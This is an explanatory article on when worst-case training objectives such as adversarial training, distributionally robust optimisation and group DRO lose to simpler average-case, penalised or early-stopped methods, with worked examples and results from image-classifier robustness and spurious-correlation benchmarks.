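# When worst-case training objectives lose to simpler ones in practice

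## What are worst-case objectives and their simpler rivals?

In machine learning, a training objective is the quantity a model is trained to minimize. For most models, that quantity is the average error over a large body of data. A worst-case objective replaces the average with a maximum, the model's error in the most damaging situation from a chosen set. That situation might be an image with slightly altered pixels, or a population made up entirely of patients the model handles badly.

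The idea of optimising for the worst case is older than deep learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit one branch of it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, models that must work for small subpopulations, controllers that learn in simulation, and chatbots that should refuse harmful requests. Published comparisons are mixed, and in a good number of them a simpler method does as well or better, even though worst-case training is in theory the right way to get a robust model. Judging those results requires knowing exactly what each method minimises.

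### Averages and maxima

A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's output is on one case, with zero for a perfect answer. Write $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a case $z$, where $z$ is an input together with its correct answer. Average-case training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

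In words: add up the losses on the $n$ training examples, divide by $n$, and choose the parameters that give the smallest result.

The worst-case or min-max objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{u \in U} \; L(\theta, u).$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty set, the situations the designer wants to guard against, and $L(\theta,u)$ is the model's loss in situation $u$. The objective is to choose the model whose highest loss over $U$ is lowest. The inner adversary is the procedure that searches for the highest-loss $u$ during training.

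What $u$ stands for depends on the field. For image classifiers it is usually a small change $\delta$ to the pixels, and the standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y) \Big).$$

In adversarial training, an adversary alters each image $x$, with label $y$, within the allowed set $S$ to raise the loss, and training minimises the mean of the resulting losses. The objective is worst-case over perturbations but average-case over images, so a model can score well on it while failing on nearly every image of a rare class.

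In reinforcement learning, where a model learns a policy by acting and collecting reward, $u$ is typically a feature of the environment such as friction or mass, and the loss is the negative of the total reward. The simpler alternative to a worst-case objective is domain randomisation, which draws environments at random from a range and minimises $\mathbb{E}_{u}\, L(\theta,u)$, the average loss over the draws. A worst-case objective can use the same set $U$ but minimises the maximum loss over it.

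### Distributions and tails

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) makes $u$ a whole probability distribution $Q$ over cases:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\, \ell(\theta; z).$$

Choose the model whose expected loss is lowest under the least favourable distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$. Everything turns on how wide $\mathcal{Q}$ is. One common choice is every distribution within a certain statistical distance of the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that so general a set can produce overly pessimistic models, tuned to distributions nobody will ever meet. They define $\mathcal{Q}$ through known groups in the data instead, and allow any mixture of those groups. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average can never exceed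 its largest term, so the worst mixture is always the single worst group. The objective, called group DRO, therefore shrinks to

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_g}\, \ell(\theta; z),$$

which says: make the loss on the worst-served group as small as possible.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) sits between the mean and the maximum. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, worked on investment portfolios and showed that one can compute it by a simple minimisation, which for a training set reads

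$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\tau} \Big( \tau + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(\ell(\theta; z_i) - \tau,\, 0\big) \Big).$$

The optimal $\tau$ is the threshold where the worst fraction begins, and only losses above it count. (Rockafellar and Uryasev label their measure by the share outside the tail, so their 0.95 is $\alpha = 0.05$ here.) As $\alpha$ approaches 1, CVaR becomes the mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, CVaR becomes the largest loss.

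CVaR is also a form of DRO. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) formulates it as training against an adversary who can reweight the training examples but can't give any example more than $1/(\alpha n)$ of the total weight. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cap is 1/100, and the adversary does the most damage by giving that weight to each of the 100 examples with the highest loss.

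### Constraints and penalties

A designer who cares about two things, say overall accuracy and accuracy on one group, can also optimise one and put a limit on the other. The constrained formulation is

$$\min_\theta \; f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta) \le \epsilon,$$

or: among the models that keep $g$ at or below the limit $\epsilon$, choose the one with the lowest $f$. The usual way to train a neural network on such a problem goes through its Lagrangian,

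$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; f(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(g(\theta) - \epsilon\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes breaking the limit. After each model update, the training procedure adds a small multiple of $g(\theta)-\epsilon$ to $\lambda$, never letting it fall below zero, so $\lambda$ rises while the model violates the limit and falls once $g(\theta)$ is below $\epsilon$. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) uses the name Dual ERM for the version based on average losses over a training sample, by analogy with ordinary ERM.

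The constrained rival is therefore also formally a min-max problem, and it can be unstable too. In a Lagrangian, the maximum is over the multipliers, one per constraint, and a single line of code can update them. Adversarial training has to search the space of altered images again for every example. A constrained problem can also include a worst-case term. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, minimises adversarial loss subject to a limit on the ordinary loss, and notes that the two can be swapped.

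A penalty is simpler still, since it fixes the weight on $g$ in advance at some $c$ and minimises $f(\theta) + c\,g(\theta)$. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that this is often the wrong default when the limit is a real requirement, because $c$ sets how heavily $g$ counts against $f$ but does not specify the level $g$ will reach. They trained a small classifier under the rule that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%, and tried 20 values of $c$ spread over six orders of magnitude. None brought the average within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, 15 hit the target. The Lagrangian model reached 84% accuracy at the limit, against 74% for the penalised model that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search might have found a good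 coefficient, and that a penalty is more natural for a soft preference.

### Three models, three winners

Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data, group B makes up the other 10%, and training can produce any of three models. To keep the CVaR row simple, suppose also that every case within a group has the same loss.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on group A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | |
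| Loss on group B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 | |
| Mean loss (average-case training) | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.173 | Model 1 |
| Larger group loss (min-max) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 | Model 2 |
| Mean loss, with B's loss at most 0.40 (constraint) | ruled out | 0.30 | 0.173 | Model 3 |
| Plain average of the two group losses (balanced) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.265 | Model 3 |
| Mean over the worst 20% of cases (CVaR) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.265 | Model 3 |

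*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) presents the objective in the balanced row and the worst-group loss as the two common ways to protect small groups. The balanced row matches the CVaR row only because the worst 20% of cases here happen to include all of B and an equal number of cases from A.

Moving from model 3 to model 2 lowers B's loss by 0.08 and doubles A's. The min-max objective reflects only the improvement for B, because A's loss doesn't affect it as long as B's is larger. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. It may not be one if B is the group in which a medical system's errors kill people.

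In the constrained version, the choice of model depends on the limit. A limit of 0.50 or above excludes nothing, and the choice is model 1. From 0.38 up to just under 0.50 the choice is model 3, from 0.30 up to just under 0.38 it is model 2, and below 0.30 no model qualifies. Min-max is thus the constrained problem with the limit applied to every group and set as low as any model can meet. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) studies these two problems and points out that relaxing the limit slightly can greatly reduce overall error. In the table, relaxing it from 0.30 to 0.38 cuts the mean loss from 0.30 to 0.173.

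Their algorithm for the relaxed problem is easy to follow by hand with a limit of 0.40, a starting multiplier of zero on B's loss, and a step size of 1. The learner first picks model 1, which puts B's loss 0.10 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.10. Two more rounds raise it to 0.30. Model 3 becomes the better choice once the multiplier passes 0.275, so the learner switches to it. B's loss is then 0.02 under the limit, and the multiplier starts to fall slowly. The procedure settles into a cycle of one round of model 1 for every five of model 3. Diana and colleagues output a random draw from all the models the learner chose. In the long run, that draw has an expected loss of exactly 0.40 on B and a mean loss of about 0.168, slightly lower than model 3's.

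A fixed penalty on B's loss would also find model 3, for any coefficient between about 0.28 and 1.59, but this is partly luck. If model 3's mean loss had been 0.25 instead of 0.173, it would still have been the best model with B's loss under 0.40, yet no coefficient would have selected it. The penalised objective would have been lowest for model 1 with coefficients below 0.8 and for model 2 with coefficients above 0.8. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this happens in a small one-variable problem. The general result, which they cite as a classical one from the study of optimising several quantities at once, is that when the trade-off curve between two quantities has a dent, a fixed weighted sum cannot reach the solutions inside it.

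### The guarantee, and what it depends on

The argument for worst-case training is that it gives a guarantee that an average cannot. If training finds a model whose maximum loss over $U$ is $v$, the model's loss is at most $v$ in every situation in $U$. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add that the model minimising this maximum has the smallest such bound of any model in the class. In the example, model 2's loss is at most 0.30 for any mix of A and B, while model 1's can reach 0.50. For image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues conclude that if the adversarial loss is small enough, no allowed attack will fool the network. Kuhn and colleagues give a statistical version of the guarantee. If the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 95%, then with at least that probability the worst-case value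 is an upper bound on the model's true expected loss.

The bound is guaranteed only if the inner search is exact. With a handful of groups, this is easy on the training data, where one computes each group's average loss and takes the largest. An exact search is harder with images. The usual adversary changes the pixels in small steps that raise the loss, and since the loss surface has many peaks, it may stop on a low one. The maximum it finds is then too small, and the true worst case can lie above the supposed bound. Robey stresses that gradient-based attacks aren't guaranteed to find even a near-optimal perturbation. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the peaks it found had very similar heights. This suggests that a much higher peak would be hard to find by the same method, though it doesn't rule one out.

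The bound also has to carry over from the training data to new data, which is harder for small groups. Diana and colleagues show that the gap between a group's training error and its true error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so the smallest group limits how far the worst-group figure can be trusted. In one of the datasets that Sagawa and colleagues use, that group has 56 photographs. A large network can memorise that many, which is why *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that group DRO achieves a low training loss for minority groups but does not ensure high test accuracy. Wider uncertainty sets also need more data. Halving the excess error typically takes about four times as many examples in ordinary average-case problems, but sixteen times or more for some of the larger sets that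 Duchi and Namkoong analyse.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee only gives an upper bound on the loss. Duchi and Namkoong say their method isn't guaranteed to beat ERM on shifts other than the worst one. Suppose group B doubles from 10% of cases to 20% after deployment. Model 1 then has a mean loss of 0.18, compared with 0.196 for model 3 and 0.30 for model 2. Group B would have to grow to about 65% of the population before model 2 became the best of the three.

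### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal is a comparison in which the simpler objective matches or beats the worst-case one. Reversals differ considerably in the evidence they provide against worst-case training, and the following sections identify the kind of each reversal.

A *reversal by design* is a loss on average performance. Sagawa and colleagues trained image models to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are the rare group. When they stopped training early, group DRO scored 91.8% on average and 88.3% on the worst group, while ERM scored 94.6% and 25.0%. Group DRO's lower average is expected, because ERM optimises the average and group DRO does not. The only question is whether the gain on the worst group justified the loss on average, and here it clearly did.

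In a *reversal on cost*, the two methods tie on the worst-case measure, but the worst-case method needs more resources, such as labels or computation. Sagawa and colleagues found this with the same photographs. When they trained both models to convergence under standard settings, each fitted the training set almost perfectly and scored 41.1% on the worst group at test time, but group DRO needed a group label for every training example. In other settings, the worst-case method needs more computation. For convex losses, Levy and colleagues prove that optimising CVaR can require on the order of $1/\alpha$ times as many gradient evaluations as ERM, or about 100 times as many for the worst 1% of cases.

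The surprising one is a *reversal on the worst case*, where the simpler method has better worst-case performance on held-out data, even though the other method was designed to improve it. Suppose that on new data model 2's loss on group B rises from 0.30 to 0.55, while model 3's rises only from 0.38 to 0.45. Model 3 is then more robust, although nobody trained it to minimise the worst case. This cannot happen on the training data if the optimiser has found the min-max solution, because that solution has the lowest worst-case loss there by definition. A reversal therefore means that at least one of three things happened: the optimiser stopped short of the solution, the solution failed to generalise, or the test's worst case was not the one in $U$.

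## Has adversarial training of image classifiers lost to simpler methods?

Adversarial training has held up against average-case methods on the test it was built for, in which an attacker with full access to a network searches for the most damaging small change to a picture. Ordinary networks fail this test almost completely, and so did most of the defences that needed less computation and looked like alternatives. Adversarial training does lose accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is expected because its objective targets altered ones. Among worst-case methods, simpler versions have matched or beaten more elaborate ones. Stopping training early worked as well as redesigning the loss, and training with a crude bound on the worst case usually produced better networks than training with precise bounds.

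Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual uncertainty set lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. Researchers write this as an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Much of the confusion in this field came from testing with weak attacks.

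### Searching for the worst picture

The inner adversary that Mądry and colleagues made standard is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a training image $x$ with label $y$, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the allowed set around $x$.
2. Compute, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
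4. Pull any value that has moved too far back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^t, y)\big),$$

where $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the pulling-back step. On CIFAR-10 they used seven rounds with a step of 2. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images in place of the originals. (A single large step would be cheaper, but networks trained that way at this radius overfitted to the one-step attack and had no robustness to PGD.)

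This might not reduce the worst-case loss, because the worst image changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the worst image exactly, the gradient at that image gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss. Neither condition holds for a real network. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

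Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture, trained on unaltered images, reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training therefore made the network much more robust, but it lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and required much more computation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold.

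The tradeoff was worse for small networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained low-capacity networks against PGD, the networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. The worst-case objective may favor this result, because no attacker can change a constant answer. With ten equally common classes, a constant answer is right a tenth of the time, while a fragile network that is accurate on ordinary images can fall to zero accuracy under attack.

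### Defences that do not search

The natural average-case alternative to adversarial training is to sample random noise from the uncertainty set instead of searching it for the worst image. Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this type, which penalises the network when Gaussian noise changes its output. It kept 94.64% accuracy on clean images but only 0.15% under 20-step PGD. A penalty based on gradients reached 95.34% on clean images and 0% under PGD. Only a third penalty, on the loss at adversarially altered images, came close to Mądry and colleagues' method, with 45.89% robust accuracy against 47.04% in the same comparison.

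A rough calculation shows why training on noise does so badly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the image, with a slope of size $g$ for each value. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction raises the loss by $3{,}072\,g\epsilon$. If each value instead moves by $\epsilon$ in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the loss typically changes by only $\sqrt{3{,}072}\,g\epsilon$, or about $55\,g\epsilon$. Training on noise therefore almost never includes anything like the attack.

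This argument applies only where there is an attacker. Blur, fog and sensor noise don't depend on a network's gradients, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer adversarial training for them, and randomly sampled variation is closer to the test conditions. The 0.15% should therefore not count against noise as a defence against bad weather. Robustness to tiny pixel changes also doesn't cover everything that happens to real photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which simple shifts and rotations fooled state-of-the-art models.

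Researchers claimed that other defences, often without any adversarial training, protected networks much better than noise did. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. The researchers who proposed them all claimed that they withstood attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on "obfuscated gradients", which means they made the gradient useless to an attacker, but images that could fool the network still existed.

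Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so a gradient-based attack has no slope to follow. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally in the forward direction, but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. In the table, ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, in 1,000 classes.

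| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the original authors' attack | Accuracy under the attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (moves each image towards a more typical one) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

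They completely broke six of the seven defenses that obfuscated gradients and partly broke the seventh. Mądry and colleagues' method was one of the two that did not obfuscate gradients, and its accuracy stayed at 47%. The other was a related method that needed less computation and whose original claims were modest.

The second row of the table shows that adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, because the designers had to train against a weaker attack when they used the encoding. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not improve its robustness either.

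Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that a single-step attack beats a many-step one, and another is that attackers without access to the network do better than attackers with it. They warned that the signs might miss some cases, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that it does not prove robustness, in particular for defences that inject random noise into the network. No number of failed attacks can establish that a defence is robust, though a single successful one can refute it. A claim that a method that takes little compute beats adversarial training therefore deserves little confidence until somebody has tested the method with an attack designed for it.

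### TRADES, a penalty with a search inside it

Zhang and colleagues' own method, TRADES, does beat the original version of adversarial training in their experiments. It starts from a simple identity. A network can fail on an attacked image because it was wrong about the original, or because it was right but the image lies so close to the decision boundary that the attacker can push it across. Hence

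$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The two parts can conflict. In one of their examples, inputs are points on a line, and the correct label alternates between segments as wide as the distance an attacker can move a point. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, since every point is within reach of a segment with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%, so it scores better under plain worst-case training, which counts only robust error.

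TRADES gives the designer a dial between the two:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big( \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + c \max_{x' \in x+S} \ell(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')) \Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the largest disagreement an attacker can create between the network's output on $x$ and its output on an altered copy $x'$, weighted by $c$ (which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$). Training uses PGD to search for the $x'$ that maximizes this disagreement. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at $x$ itself the disagreement is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Training then updates the network to reduce the sum of the two terms. The second term doesn't use the label, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

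On a mid-sized network, raising $c$ in TRADES from 0.1 to 1 lifted robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only six more points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another five. On the larger architecture that Mądry and colleagues used, TRADES with $c=6$ reached 56.61% robust and 84.92% clean accuracy, compared with 47.04% and 87.30% for their method. With $c=1$, TRADES was slightly better than their method on both measures, at 49.14% and 88.64%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, where contestants attacked each other's models.

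This result is no evidence for dropping the worst case, because the penalty that beat the min-max objective itself contains a maximum and needs the same computationally intensive search. The difference is that the designer could choose how much weight to give robustness. Robey studies a softer, probabilistic version of adversarial training as well as the constrained one.

### Stopping early

A year later, most of the apparent advantage of TRADES disappeared. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the original PGD training on CIFAR-10 and measured robust error on test images throughout. When they cut the learning rate after 100 passes through the data, robust test error dropped at once to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting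 and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives errors in percent. The "best" columns show the point in training with the lowest robust test error, and the radius is 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

| Dataset | Robust error, best | Robust error, end | Clean error, best | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
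| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the first three datasets, clean error kept falling slightly while robust error rose, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because they come from further training of networks that other researchers had released, the final robust error varied by about nine points, and clean error also rose.

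Rice and colleagues then asked whether early stopping alone would recover the gains of newer methods. They tested the best checkpoint of plain PGD training, using the same architecture and 20-step attack as the TRADES experiments. Its robust error was 42.3%, against the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Under their own slightly stronger attack, robust error was 43.2% for plain training and 45.0% for TRADES, and plain training was also two points better on clean images. When they ran both methods to the end, TRADES finished at 50.6% and plain training at 51.4%. The reported lead of TRADES therefore seems to have come largely from comparing a TRADES network at its best checkpoint with a plain PGD network trained past its best checkpoint.

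Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoints in that comparison by test performance, which makes robust error look lower than it is. To check how much this mattered, they held out 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop. On a smaller network, this gave 46.9% robust error, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set, so the bias was small. The TRADES comparison alone is not enough to support their broader claim that early stopping matches virtually all the algorithmic improvements published up to then.

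Other standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. When training ran to the end, two kinds of penalty on the network's weights left robust error at 53.0% and 55.2%, and two ways of distorting or blending the training images left it at 48.8% and 49.1%. Larger networks helped at every stage of training but overfitted about as much. The only remedy that clearly beat early stopping alone was to combine it with 500,000 further images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which lowered robust error to 40.2%.

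Here, oddly, an objective lost to a less thorough attempt at optimising it. The inner adversary was the same throughout, and training did lower the adversarial loss. The problem was generalisation, because the network that came closer to the min-max solution on the training images had worse worst-case performance on new images.

### Training on a bound

PGD can miss the worst image, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. For the whole set of allowed images, it computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value each neuron can take. At the output, it combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others, and training minimises the loss on these scores. If the correct class still scores highest, no allowed change to the image can change the prediction, and the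 image counts as certified.

Methods differ in how closely the ranges fit. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the crudest because it ignores how neurons depend on each other. For example, suppose a network has a single input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two identical neurons, each computing $\max(x+w, 0)$ with an adjustable weight $w$, and outputs the difference between them. The output is always zero. But with $w = 0.5$, IBP gives each neuron a range of 0 to 1.5, and therefore gives the output a range of −1.5 to 1.5. Tighter methods track how the neurons depend on $x$, so some of the excess width cancels.

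In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that the method with the loosest bounds usually performed best in practice, even though they prove that a strictly tighter method would do at least as well as a looser one with a perfect optimiser. Their tightness score measures how much each method can certify on one fixed, ordinarily trained network. The last two columns give the share of test images certified after training with that method.

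| Method | Tightness | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and a close second in the other. The comparison with hBox is the most informative because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on any fixed network.

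Their explanation rests on two properties of the training loss. The first is continuity, which hBox lacks, as the example with two neurons shows. While $w$ is below 1, hBox cannot determine whether the neurons are always on, and its lower bound on the output is $-(1+w)$, which approaches −2 as $w$ approaches 1. At $w=1$ both neurons are on for every allowed input, so hBox accounts for the cancellation between them and its bound jumps to the correct value of 0. The IBP bound does not jump and is −2 at $w=1$. The hBox bound is never worse than the IBP bound, but when $w$ is below 1 its slope pushes gradient descent towards smaller $w$, away from the jump. A large network has many such jumps.

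Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by an amount $\delta$ along the gradient, the IBP and hBox bounds are piecewise linear in $\delta$. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials in $\delta$ with a degree of up to $2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$, where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer, $B = \lfloor L/2 \rfloor - 1$, and $L$ is the number of layers. For five layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

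The table alone only modestly supports this account. Every method that lost to IBP has at least one of the two faults, but the number of faults doesn't predict how those methods rank. CROWN-IBP (R) has both and still beat DeepZ, which has one. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it varies continuity on purpose. Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every range by a fixed amount, and compared this with versions that widened the ranges by less but in jumps. On MNIST, at one setting, the continuous version certified 73.4% of images and a version with few jumps certified 78.3%. With 100 times as many jumps the share was 68.0%, and with 1,000 times as many it was 11.3%, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. All the versions with jumps had tighter bounds than the continuous one, so looseness can't explain the drop.

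Attempts to fix the methods with tighter bounds mostly removed one fault by introducing another, and no modified version beat IBP. But training on a combination of the IBP and CROWN-IBP (R) losses often outperforms IBP alone, so the tighter bound has some value when a smoother loss stabilises the optimisation. In 2021, Jovanović and colleagues still saw a large gap between the robustness that could be proved and the robustness that networks showed under attack.

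IBP's success isn't evidence for average-case training, because all the methods in this comparison are worst-case methods. It does show a different cause of failure from robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, training more or less finds a solution, but that solution generalises poorly. The tight bounds fail because gradient descent never finds the better solutions they allow.

### The leaderboard and the role of data

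Since about 2020, researchers have been able to compare networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks with no settings for the defender to tune. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. The best of the 98 in the main CIFAR-10 category has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% robust accuracy, measured with an easier attack, and 87.3% clean accuracy. Adversarial training has therefore improved on both measures since 2017.

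Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar architecture, and found an average gap of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Counting only exact architecture matches lowers the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and barely changes the others. Some of the robust networks also had extra training data, so the method itself may reduce accuracy by more than these gaps. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary network has 99.5%. The robust CIFAR-10 system closest to that record is 4.3 points below it, and it combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. For a product that nobody is likely to attack, average-case training is still the better choice.

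It is hard to tell from the leaderboard how much of the rise in robust accuracy came from data, because entries also differ in network size and training method. A 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled images scores 59.53% under AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2020 network trained by a fast single-step method at 43.21% and a 2023 network at 70.69%. The best controlled figure comes from Rice and colleagues, who kept the network and the attack fixed and gained 6.5 points from half a million extra images. That is more than they gained over early stopping from any change to the loss or the regularisation.

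*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* summarises later experiments in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the size of both the network and the synthetic dataset, although poor-quality synthetic images limited the benefit of scale. A simple change, using more varied data, therefore accounts for a substantial part of the progress, but it supplemented adversarial training rather than replacing it. The same experiments suggest that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people as well. A network that keeps the original label for an image that now looks like another animal is arguably wrong.

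## Does optimising for the worst group beat balancing the data?

Group DRO avoids the difficult search that adversarial training needs. But on three of the four standard benchmarks, it does about as well as ordinary training on data balanced across groups, which can take a fraction of the time. On the fourth, group DRO scores more than eight points higher. The rankings also depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers tuned each method and whether they had group labels when they chose the final model.

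### Birds on the wrong background

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being part of what makes the answer right. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset, Waterbirds, around one. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background:

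| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of these images right, but it would be wrong about every waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, would therefore be zero. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them.

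Researchers usually test on three other datasets. One is CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so models learn to associate those words with contradiction. The third is CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which those that mention a demographic group, such as Muslims or women, are toxic about twice as often as the rest.

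### How group DRO sets its weights

Group DRO gives every group $g$ a weight $q_g$, and the weights add up to one. Each round of training works like this:

1. Draw a training example from a random group $g$ and compute the model's loss $\ell$ on it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
3. Take a gradient step on the model, with its size multiplied by $q_g$.

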